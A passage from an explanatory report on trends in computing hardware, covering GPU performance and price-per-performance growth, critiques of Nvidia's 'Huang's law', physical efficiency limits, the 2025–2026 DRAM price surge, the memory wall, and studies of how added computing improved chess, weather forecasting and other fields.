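| Peak speed, 64-bit, chips with few 64-bit units | 20.1% | 3.79 years |
| Price at launch, not adjusted for inflation | 14.8% | 5.03 years |
| Rated power | 4.6% | About 15 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
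| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31.3% | 2.5 years |

The speed of these chips has grown faster than Moore's two-year doubling, but memory bandwidth takes more than three years to double.

Chip prices have also risen, fastest for the best GPU of each year, at 22.7% a year. The power rating of those GPUs went from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Under Dennard scaling, faster chips needed no additional power, but part of the progress since then has come from using more power. Efficiency still improved, as the 16-bit speed per watt of the best chips grew by 55% a year, doubling every 1.57 years.

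Much of this progress came from design changes that engineers can make only once. In 2016 Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, and in 2017 it added Tensor Cores, units that only multiply and add small matrices. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while a first-generation Tensor Core does 64 of each, enough to multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third. Together, these changes made 16-bit arithmetic roughly ten times faster. Nvidia also made its chips larger until they approached the maximum area that chip-printing equipment can expose at once. Since 2024 it has sold GPUs made of two joined chips.

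Some of the gain came from sacrificing speed at high-precision arithmetic. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen. In 2025, AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic but about equal at 16-bit. An AI developer using 16-bit arithmetic would therefore see much faster progress across the same series of Nvidia chips than a climate scientist using 64-bit.

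Rahman's analysis for Epoch AI, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds slower growth in 16-bit speed for the same kind of hardware, at 36% a year compared with 62% in Del Sozzo's data. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that Epoch AI's analyses cover about 170 devices from many makers, including some that few people used, and treat Tensor Cores as a separate series. Del Sozzo's team combines Tensor Cores with ordinary cores because both compete for space on the same chip. Its rate describes what a typical AI developer experienced after moving programs to Tensor Cores, while Epoch AI's is closer to the progress of a fixed type of circuit across the industry.

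The estimates differ much less for 32-bit arithmetic per dollar, which improved by 31% a year according to Del Sozzo and colleagues and by 30% according to Epoch AI. A third analysis that they discuss, by Baily and colleagues, found that the cost fell by 24% a year across many classes of GPU, equivalent to 32% more computing per dollar. Because the three results are so close, about 30% a year is a fairly safe figure for general-purpose arithmetic on GPUs.

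### Huang's law and shorter numbers

Nvidia itself reports much faster progress. "Huang's law", named after its chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that the AI performance of GPUs grows far faster than under Moore's law. In 2024 Nvidia reported a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024. That is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

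Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the two figures in this comparison measure different operations. The P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200's is for 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. Multiplying shorter numbers takes fewer transistors. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs 300 transistors and a 16-bit one 4,800. In practice, halving the number of bits usually doubles a GPU's speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four in the comparison.

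The figure for the B200 also assumes sparsity, which means the chip skips half of the multiplications because at least two of every four numbers are zero. This doubles the nominal speed but works only for data with that pattern. Dividing the thousandfold gain by four for the shorter numbers and by two for sparsity leaves a factor of about 130, or a doubling every 1.1 years. Because the B200 consists of two joined chips, the gain per chip is about 66-fold, or a doubling every 1.3 years.

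The thousandfold figure has some meaning as a record of the past, since Nvidia's customers do benefit from 4-bit arithmetic when their programs tolerate it. It fails as a forecast because a number can't have less than one bit. Only two more halvings are possible after four bits, and most programs would stop working properly long before reaching one bit.

A milder version of the same objection applies to the trends of Del Sozzo and colleagues. Chips before 2016 had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, so their 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for those years and then switches to 16-bit speeds. They defend this by arguing that older chips did handle 16-bit work with their 32-bit circuits. From 2020, their 32-bit series includes a Tensor Core format that is only about as precise as a 16-bit number. Only the 64-bit series has the same precision throughout, and its doubling time is about two years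 at best. But Nvidia stopped prioritizing 64-bit arithmetic, so that series probably understates what its engineers could have achieved.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at these rates. They expect diminishing returns from lower precision and from joining chips together, two of the main sources of recent progress.

### What the average dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

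Epoch AI's newest estimate, the growth of 49% a year mentioned earlier, takes sales into account, whereas a list of chips by launch date gives a rarely sold model as much weight as a bestseller. For every quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of all the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. To compare chips with different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits per operation. This removes one of the main faults of Huang's law, because a chip's measured performance doesn't rise when it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

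The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling time between 1.4 and 2.3 years. The interval is wide partly because progress was uneven. Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers replaced the H100 and related chips with Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, noticeably less than the fitted trend.

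The path is uneven because Epoch AI assigns most chips a single price for their whole time on sale, so the average can improve only when buyers switch to a better chip. Blackwell chips had no sales in the third quarter of 2024 and made up 79% of spending by the end of 2025. The switch to Blackwell is now largely over, and further growth depends on the next generation of chips. The series stops at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI's sales estimates for later quarters are still incomplete.

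Prices are another source of uncertainty. Nvidia sells its chips at a high margin. Google and Amazon long made theirs mainly for their own data centers, so for their chips Epoch AI counts only what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but an outside customer could not have bought it at that price.

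The estimate also relies on peak specifications, which give a chip's speed when every unit is busy. Real programs run slower than this, by an amount that depends on the software, the network between chips and the speed of memory. A constant shortfall would not affect the growth rate. But if memory bandwidth keeps growing more slowly than arithmetic speed, newer chips may spend more time waiting for data, and useful performance per dollar would then grow more slowly than 49% a year.

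Epoch AI's longer-run estimate was lower, at around 30% a year (Rahman, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, 2024). Part of the gap could come from the short period of the new estimate, which contains one large change of hardware generation. But the definition of performance probably matters more. Longer series usually follow a single number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, uses Epoch AI's data on peak 32-bit speed, so it misses most of the gains from Tensor Cores at lower precision, which the new estimate includes.

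A comparison over nine years instead of three supports this explanation. Using the same precision-adjusted measure, Epoch AI calculated a 37-fold gain per dollar from the P100 to the GB300, which also works out at about 49% a year. A comparison of two chips is limited evidence, but it suggests that the faster rate isn't just a result of the Blackwell boom.

None of these price series includes running costs such as electricity, cooling and buildings, as Our World in Data notes of its own figures. In Del Sozzo's data, speed per watt has grown faster than speed per dollar, so the purchase price has probably become a larger part of the total cost of a calculation, and energy a smaller part.

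### How much room physics leaves

Distance limits how fast a computer can work through a sequence of steps. In one clock cycle of an H100, light in a vacuum travels 16 centimetres. Signals on a chip are much slower because each wire has to charge up before the far end registers a change. Thinner wires have more resistance, so they take longer to charge. If the clock ran 100 times as fast, even light would cover only 1.6 millimetres per cycle, a small part of the width of a large GPU. In a data center, a signal that crosses 100 metres at the speed of light arrives about 600 clock cycles later. Engineers can keep adding chips, but the farther apart the chips are, the longer results take to travel between them.

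The other limit concerns energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k · T · ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Switching a group of transistors that performs one logical step takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules in current chips, according to figures that Ho and colleagues collected. That is between 35,000 and 35 million times Landauer's bound. A whole 16-bit operation takes about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or some 50 million times the bound for a single bit.

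Ordinary silicon chips can't close this gap completely. At Landauer's bound, random heat would flip a stored bit about half the time, and reliable storage needs ten to a hundred times as much energy. Each arithmetic operation also requires switching many transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate 30 to 3,000 for each 4-bit operation, even on a very efficient chip.

The wires between transistors now probably use more energy than the transistors do. Sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. Shrinking the transistors doesn't help much, because a wire's capacitance depends mainly on its length, and chip makers have not meaningfully reduced the capacitance per centimetre in one or two decades.

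Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that switching, wires and leakage together limit conventional silicon to about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. They aim for accuracy only to within a factor of ten, so the remaining gain could be as small as 20-fold or as large as 2,000-fold.

A factor of 200 is 7.6 doublings. GPU energy efficiency in 32-bit arithmetic has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips would reach the limit around 2044. If the remaining factor were 20, they would reach it around 2035, and if it were 2,000, around 2053. Del Sozzo's faster doubling time of 1.57 years would move the central estimate from 2044 to 2035. The slower rate is the better guide, because that faster trend includes the one-time gain from moving from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, while the estimate of the limit already assumes 4-bit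 numbers.

Better efficiency in conventional chips could therefore supply a little more than half of the 13.3 doublings needed to go from a hundredth of the human level to a hundred times that level. The rest would have to come from more electricity, better programs or a different kind of hardware. If efficiency reached a ceiling, computing could still grow because buyers could pay for more chips and power. But at a given power price, the electricity for each operation would cost a fixed amount, and the total cost per operation could not fall below that amount.

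Reversible circuits, which never discard information, could in principle avoid Landauer's bound, because it applies only when a computer erases information. Ho and colleagues leave these designs out of their estimate because they would require engineers to rethink the whole chip. Jonathan Koomey, whose data established the historical trend in efficiency, has argued that human ingenuity is the only real limit on it. If efficiency had kept doubling at the pace he originally measured, about every 1.6 years, chips would reach Landauer's bound around 2050, according to *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*. At the slower pace since 2000, closing the 50-million-fold gap would take until about 2090, though conventional silicon would run out of improvements decades earlier.

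## Memory: size, price and the speed of access

A processor can calculate only with data that have reached it, so faster arithmetic is of little use when memory is too small or too slow. Engineers compare memories by capacity, price per gigabyte, bandwidth (the amount of data delivered per second) and latency (the delay between a request for data and their arrival). A memory can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares an ordinary memory module with a stack of the special memory that AI chips use. The stack holds less than the module, 48 gigabytes against 64, but delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second against the module's 51. Both have a latency of 10 to 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

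At the clock rate of Nvidia's H100, 100 nanoseconds is about 180 cycles, long enough for nearly 100 million 16-bit operations at peak speed. The chip can do other work in that time if it has any. If the next step needs the data still being fetched, the chip has to wait, and more bandwidth doesn't shorten the wait. If every step of a program needs a new item from memory, and which item it needs depends on the result of the previous step, the program can run at most ten million steps a second at this latency, however fast the processor is.

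### The price of a gigabyte since 1957

The main memory of modern computers is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as a small electric charge. John McCallum, a retired professor of computer science, collected memory prices going back to 1957, when computers still stored bits in tiny magnetic rings. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* converts his prices to 2020 dollars and compares them with a series from the market research firm Objective Analysis.

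| Series | Yearly fall in price, whole period | Yearly fall in price from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| McCallum, 1957–2018 | 36% (halving in 1.5 years) | 15% (4.3 years) |
| Objective Analysis, 1991–2019 | 33% (1.7 years) | 12% (5.4 years) |

The second series may not be independent of the first, since AI Impacts doesn't know where its data come from.

Falling 36% a year for 61 years, the price of a gigabyte dropped by a factor of about a trillion. Nordhaus's post-war rate for computing is also equivalent to a 36% annual fall in price, so memory capacity got cheaper about as fast as computation over the long run. Memory prices began to lag around 2010. McCallum's two rates imply that prices halved about every 1.4 years before then, and that the halving time has roughly tripled since.

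DRAM density used to double every 18 months, growing about 100-fold in a decade, but it has only doubled in the past decade, according to *Memory Mania*, an analysis of the memory industry by Patel, Wang and Xie (2026). The slowdown has a physical cause in the DRAM cell, which consists of one transistor and one capacitor that holds the charge. The capacitors are now nearly 100 times as tall as they are wide and hold just tens of thousands of electrons, a signal so faint that small variations in manufacturing or temperature can cause errors. Ma and Patterson track the capacity of a single chip, which used to quadruple every three to six years. The latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten years.

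Better technology now lowers the cost per bit so slowly that prices depend more on how many factories memory makers have built and how much memory customers want.

### How far prices rose in 2025 and 2026

Large buyers purchase memory chips under contracts, and traders sell the rest on a spot market for immediate delivery. The contract price of a 16-gigabit (2-gigabyte) chip of the current DDR5 standard rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The spot price of 16 gigabits of the older DDR4 standard rose even more, from about $3.20 in March 2025 to $74.10 by April 2026, according to PC Gamer's *RAM spot prices are down by 5%*. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier while shipments were up only about 4%, so nearly all the increase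 came from higher prices.

By late November, the spot price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip had fallen by about 7% in three weeks, while the price of DDR5 was still rising slightly, according to GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання*, a Ukrainian report on TrendForce's price data. In August, Tom's Hardware found no shop selling 32 gigabytes of DDR5 for less than $379. The table converts these prices and TechRadar's to dollars per gigabyte.

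| Price | Date | Dollars per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest 32 gigabytes of DDR5 in shops | August 2026 | 12 |
| Average across all types of DRAM | Third quarter of 2026 | 15 |
| Contract price, 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | September 2026 | 24 |
| Spot price, 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | Late November 2026 | 30 |
| Spot price, 8-gigabit DDR4 chip | Late November 2026 | 43 |

In August 2026 the computer scientist Daniel Lemire published charts in which memory prices were back at 2007 levels. TechSpot reported that he called this a "historical anomaly". Whether 2007 is the right year depends on which price he means. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which continues McCallum's dataset, uses the cheapest retail listing, in nominal dollars by default and constant 2024 dollars as an option. Since mid-2024 that listing has been the cheapest new consumer module on Amazon each month. This change of method came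 shortly before the price rise, but it could hardly explain an increase of several hundred percent.

The "2007 level" is vague because DRAM prices were falling fast late that year. They fell 32% a quarter between August and December 2007 and 40% a quarter in late 2008, according to Chip History Center's *The DRAM crash of 2008*. By the end of 2008 they were at roughly a third of their August 2007 level, and then they recovered. Patel and colleagues give a contract price that peaked at about $46.50 in the first half of 2010 and fell to about $25 by that November. They label it as the price of 2 gigabits, but it makes sense only as the price of a 2-gigabyte module. At $46.50 for 2 gigabits, memory would have cost 23 times as much per bit in 2010 as at its next great peak in 2018, and prices fell far more slowly than that in the 2010s.

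The price per gigabyte therefore fell from about $23 to $12.50 during 2010. The DDR5 contract price of September 2026 matches the 2010 peak in nominal dollars. US consumer prices have risen by about half since 2010, so after inflation it matches the price later that year. The cheapest retail memory, which is closest to what Stanford records, cost about as much in August 2026 as contract memory did in November 2010, and less after inflation. Only the spot prices in the table exceed the 2010 peak, and after inflation only the DDR4 spot price does. On most measures, then, 2010 is a better match for 2026 prices than 2007.

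The rise set DRAM prices back 16 years partly because they had been falling so slowly. According to an analyst quoted by TechRadar, DRAM went from 20–30 cents per gigabit to about $2, roughly an eightfold increase. Prices would have taken less than five years to fall by that factor at the long-run rate of 36% a year, but 13 years at the 2010s rate of 15%.

### Why memory for AI makes other memory scarce

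AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of up to 16 DRAM chips right beside the processor. Manufacturers make HBM on the same production lines as ordinary DRAM and have been diverting capacity to it (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). A gigabyte of HBM also uses more of a wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. This is because the vertical connections between the layers take up space, and one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack.

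TrendForce, a market research firm, says only that HBM needs "significantly more" wafers. *Will RAM Ever Be Cheap Again?*, a personal blog post on soychristian.pages.dev, says it needs three to four times as many per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. The post is weak evidence on its own, but its ratio is consistent with TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, which estimates that HBM costs about three times as much to make. If the ratio is three and a maker of ordinary DRAM moves 20% of its wafers to HBM, its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 20%. The HBM replaces only a third of the lost gigabytes, so the maker's total output falls by about 13%.

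Memory makers first moved capacity to HBM because it earned them more. HBM3e, the version most AI chips used in 2025, had cost four to five times as much as ordinary server memory. But ordinary DRAM then became so expensive that some makers moved capacity back to it, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. HBM prices were slower to rise because makers set them once a year. TrendForce expects HBM prices to reach several times their previous level in 2027 (*Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM*, 2026).

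Memory is becoming a large part of the cost of computing for AI developers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash (the memory used for long-term storage) take up 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will take up 68% in 2027. The 2027 forecast depends on prices staying high. Epoch AI's price-performance series for AI chips ends in 2025, so it misses most of this increase.

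### A shortage on top of a slower trend

Memory makers' profits are the best evidence that this is a shortage and that memory has not become fundamentally harder to make. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to generate about $300 billion in free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, some 65% more than in the entire previous decade. Prices that far above cost attract new factories, which have ended every earlier boom. After Windows PCs set off a boom in 1993, makers announced about 50 new plants in 1995 and 1996, and prices fell by more than 60%. Patel and colleagues find that such booms usually reversed within one or two years, though they expect this one to be bigger and last longer.

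TrendForce does not expect the plants now under construction to add much output before 2028. It forecasts that average DRAM prices will rise by 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027 and by no more than 5% in each of the third and fourth quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). In its main scenario, TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to start falling in early 2028, or in late 2027 in its pessimistic scenario, according to 聯合新聞網's Taiwanese news report *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*.

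Some in the industry think the old cycle no longer applies. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* argues that data center operators now care more about getting memory than about its price. SK hynix's chief executive predicts that demand will exceed supply beyond 2030, but his company benefits if customers believe him and sign long contracts. But buyers did react to prices in late 2026. Phone and PC makers bought less memory, Chinese cloud companies cut their orders, and spot prices for flash fell by about 20% within weeks, according to TechRadar's *NAND prices could finally be set to fall*.

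So prices will probably fall a lot once the new plants are running. But returning to the trend would mean the slow decline of the 2010s, because new factories don't make the capacitor easier to shrink. AI developers can expect even less relief. Ma and Patterson report that both a gigabyte of HBM and a unit of its bandwidth became 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025, before most of the shortage, because taller stacks are harder to make. By contrast, a gigabyte of DDR4 became 46% cheaper between 2022 and 2025. Ma and Patterson expect this divergence to continue in the long run, despite the surge of 2026.

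### The memory wall

Computer scientists worried long before AI chips that memory would hold processors back, and in 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem the "memory wall". *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates their argument with an example. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Suppose each operation takes one cycle and needs one item of data, which is in the cache 80% of the time and in DRAM otherwise. A hundred operations then need 20 fetches from DRAM. If a fetch takes five cycles, the fetches take 100 cycles, as long as the arithmetic. If it takes 50 cycles, the fetches take 1,000, and the arithmetic units are idle at least 90% of the time, so making them faster gains almost nothing.

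The example assumes that fetches happen one after another. Real processors overlap many of them, so the limit is often bandwidth instead of latency, but the reasoning is the same. Wulf and McKee pointed out that processors and DRAM were both improving exponentially, but at different rates, and that "the difference between diverging exponentials also grows exponentially." If computing speed doubles every a years and memory speed every b years, the ratio between them after t years has grown by

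2^(t/a) / 2^(t/b) = 2^(t · (1/a − 1/b))

which is itself an exponential.

Gholami and colleagues found that the peak computing speed of server hardware grew about 60,000-fold over 20 years (3.0-fold every two years), while DRAM bandwidth grew 100-fold (1.6-fold every two years) and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 30-fold (1.4-fold every two years). For each operation the hardware could do at peak speed, memory therefore delivered about 1/600 as much data as 20 years earlier, and the links between chips about 1/2,000 as much. Latency has been even harder to improve than bandwidth.

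Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth of the memory outside the processor in Nvidia's datacenter chips doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years, while 16-bit computing speed doubled every 1.43 years. At those rates, speed grows about 128-fold in ten years and bandwidth about eightfold, so the data supplied per operation falls about sixteenfold, halving every 2.5 years.

Part of this gap comes from the switch to shorter numbers, since a 16-bit number takes up half as many bytes as a 32-bit one. The gap is smaller when precision is held constant. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 and their memory bandwidth 17-fold, so the data available per operation fell by a factor of 4.7. Speed has outgrown bandwidth on either measure, but the 16-bit figures overstate how fast the gap has widened.

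How much memory speed limits a program depends on how often the program reuses the data it has fetched. Engineers call the number of operations per byte fetched the program's arithmetic intensity. At 16-bit precision, an H100 has to do about 240 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, based on its peak speed and the fastest memory of its generation. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on 3n² numbers, or n/3 operations per byte at 16 bits, so the matrices need more than about 720 rows and columns to reach that level. Multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers uses each entry of the matrix only once, for one multiplication and one addition. That is about one operation per byte, so the H100 would run at less than half a percent of its peak speed.

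Gholami and colleagues measured the effect on an Intel processor with two language models of similar size, BERT-Base and GPT-2. Both needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it produces text piece by piece and has to fetch its stored numbers again for every piece, while BERT processes a whole text at once. The same bottleneck limits how fast today's language models can generate text.

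Rising from a hundredth of the human level to a hundred times that level requires 13.3 doublings, which would take 19 years at the pace of 16-bit arithmetic but 45 years at the pace of memory bandwidth. The longer figure applies to a program limited by the bandwidth of a fixed number of chips. Developers who can split the work among more chips can raise the total bandwidth much faster, but they then depend on the links between chips, which have improved more slowly than memory bandwidth.

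### What it costs to keep the processor supplied

A program that reuses data soon can read it from a cache instead of DRAM. Caches are made of SRAM, which is faster but usually takes six transistors per bit, so they occupy chip area that could otherwise hold arithmetic units. CPUs devote a lot of space to caches. Gholami and colleagues note that CPUs handle bandwidth-limited problems much better than GPUs do, but have a peak speed about ten times lower.

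Cerebras and Groq built AI chips that relied entirely on SRAM, and Cerebras used a whole wafer as a single chip. According to Ma and Patterson, this approach was plausible when the companies started about a decade ago, but language models soon outgrew the memory on the chips, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

Stacked memory gets its bandwidth from many short wires. The first HBM stacks, introduced in 2013, had 1,024 connections that each carried a billion bits a second, for a total of 128 gigabytes a second. HBM4, introduced in 2026, has 2,048 connections that are each eight times as fast, so its bandwidth is 16 times as high. The maximum capacity of a stack has also grown sixteenfold, from 4 to 64 gigabytes. Bandwidth and capacity have thus each doubled every 3.25 years on average, almost exactly the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips.

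Short wires also save energy. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, cite estimates that reading 64 bits from ordinary DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), hundreds of times as much as an arithmetic operation. Ma and Patterson's rough figures for power and bandwidth imply that the same read takes about 1,900 picojoules from a DDR5 module and about 200 from an HBM4 stack.

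These gains come with a higher cost per gigabyte and a dependence on scarce wafers. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its coming Rubin Ultra chip, because DRAM is in short supply and the next version of HBM may be late. At the same capacity per layer, each stack would hold a third less memory.

Programmers can also save memory by doing more arithmetic. When they train a neural network, they can discard some intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Gholami and colleagues report that this can reduce the memory needed by up to a factor of five with only 20% more computation, which is worthwhile on chips whose arithmetic units would otherwise be idle until data arrived.

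Another proposal is to stack flash in the same way as DRAM. Such a stack could hold about 512 gigabytes, ten times as much as a comparable HBM stack, and transfer data at the same rate when read. But each read would take microseconds to begin, and repeated writing wears flash out. So Ma and Patterson suggest using it for data that rarely change, such as the weights of a trained AI model, and ordinary DRAM for everything else.

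## What more computing buys: case studies and experiments

The records of price, speed and memory don't show how much better a program gets with ten times as much computing. Researchers have tried to find out by studying the history of fields that have relied on computers for decades, and by running experiments that change the amount of computing but keep the program the same.

### Five fields, from chess to oil wells

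The broadest historical study is by Thompson and colleagues. They plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and fitted a straight line to each.

| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Change per tenfold increase in computing | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points higher | 88% |
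| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points higher | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error | 22 | 0.33 °F lower | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points higher | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 33 | 43 percentage points higher, after removing the time trend | 85% |

The chess data run from a 1957 program to the 2019 computer world championship. The ratings come from games against people until 2006 and from games between programs after that. For Go, the team worked out ratings from the ranks of human opponents and the handicaps in each game, and wrote to developers to fill gaps. The weather data come from NOAA, the US weather agency. The average error in its temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

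The evidence for the other two fields, protein folding and oil, is thin. Protein folding here means predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of building blocks. The team read about 200 papers from the field's regular contest but could extract the computing used for only five entries. For oil, the team planned to study four companies but kept only BP, because two others had too few data points and Chevron's success rate repeatedly jumped implausibly between 0 and 100%.

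The BP figure is also hard to take literally. According to the paper, success rates would fall by 14 percentage points a year if computing stayed the same, because the easy wells are gone. At that rate, even a 100% success rate would drop to zero in about seven years. The 43-point gain depends on subtracting this trend, so it is of little use for predicting what a tenfold increase in computing would do for an oil company today.

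The way chess programs search gives a clear reason to expect logarithmic returns. A program works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, then evaluates the resulting positions. If each side always had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean evaluating a million. Each further move multiplies the number of positions by ten. Programs lower this multiplier by dropping weak moves early, but the number of moves they can look ahead still grows only with the logarithm of computing power. If every further move adds about the same strength, then every tenfold increase in computing also adds a roughly constant amount of strength.

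Doubling the resolution of a weather model's grid in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing, so resolution grows as the cube root of computing power, which is a power law.

### How much of the credit belongs to computing

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields. "Explains" here means that the fitted line reproduces that share of the differences in performance. A line can fit well even if more computing power didn't cause the improvement.

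Computing power grew exponentially in all five fields, so its logarithm rose roughly linearly over time. In the weather data, the year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power. A plot of forecast errors against the date would therefore look almost as convincing as one against computing power. Satellites, sensors and forecasting methods improved over the same decades, and the regression counts any gains from them as gains from computing. The paper acknowledges part of this problem when it says that computing's share implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to make use of it.

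The paper's main defence is that practitioners have tested the effect of more computing directly. NOAA, for example, checks whether a forecast improves when its computers run for two hours instead of one, and uses the results to justify buying new machines. Such tests are good evidence that more computing helps, but they don't show that it accounts for 94% of the progress.

A common statistical remedy is to test whether performance rose more when computing rose more, instead of comparing their levels. When the team did this, the effect in Go fell only slightly, to 209 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing. In chess it fell to 93, and computing explained only 3% of the variation. For weather, only the three-day forecasts still showed a statistically significant effect. The test is demanding because programmers may need years to exploit a new machine. The chess estimate is also noisy,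 with a typical error of nearly 1,800 Elo points, so it is weak evidence either way.

The paper's appendix contains a better test, in which Rosetta@home, a project that predicts protein structures on volunteers' computers, ran the same program with increasing amounts of computing. The table of results gives coefficients of 0.003 to 0.008 per tenfold increase on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. The text of the appendix reports gains of 3% to 8%, about the size of the historical estimate, but the table's standard errors and test statistics fit the smaller numbers, so the text is probably wrong by a factor of ten. If so, computing alone produced roughly a tenth of the 6.7-point gain found in the historical record, and most of the rest came from better methods such as AlphaFold.

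### Old chess programs on new machines

Chess allows cleaner experiments, because a program from the 1990s still runs on a modern computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, tested Rebel 6, which was rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. On a modern server, with about 200 times as much computing per move, Rebel played 1,911 games against the modern program Stockfish 13, drawing 18 and losing the rest. That result implies a rating of 2,689, so the additional computing added 274 points. This is about 120 points per tenfold increase in computing, half of what the historical data suggest.

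Stockfish on a modern PC rated 1,215 points above Rebel on the old one. Faster hardware closed 23% of that gap, and hippke credits the other 77% to better software. Hardware made up a larger share over a shorter period. Running Stockfish 3, from 2013, on the processors of 2021, which were eight times as fast, closed half of its gap to Stockfish 13 on a public rating list. The gap is larger in the Stockfish team's own tests, and by that measure hardware closed only 30% of it.

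The reverse experiment puts a new program on slow hardware. For *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke made Stockfish 8 play against a copy of itself with half as much computing per move, then halved the amount again, 12 times in all. The program's rating fell from 3,302 to 1,903. The first four halvings lowered it by only 97 points, or about 80 per tenfold reduction in computing, while the last three lowered it by 813, or about 900 per tenfold. Some steps at the fast end used as few as 100 games, so the individual figures are rough. Even so, the gain from each doubling clearly shrinks as computing grows, and at the top of the range returns are worse than logarithmic.

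The flattening may be partly due to chess itself, where nobody can do better than perfect play and very strong players mostly draw. It also depends on the program. With another program, Houdini 3, the gains started to flatten only at several times as much computing per move.

The same experiments show how much hardware a better program can replace. In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. An earlier post by hippke, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a PC from 1994, a claim that Thompson and colleagues repeat. The 2021 post used measured speeds instead of MIPS ratings and moved the date to 1997. Ordinary PC programs of the time reached that level only around 2006, so better software was worth about nine years of hardware progress.

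The credit therefore can't be divided into fixed shares for hardware and software. An old program gains little from a fast machine because its programmers never designed it for one, and a modern program loses much of its advantage on very slow machines. A good part of the progress came from running modern programs on fast machines.

### Why the same result can be logarithmic or a power law

The exact conversion from an Elo difference of d points to odds of winning is

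odds = 10^(d/400)

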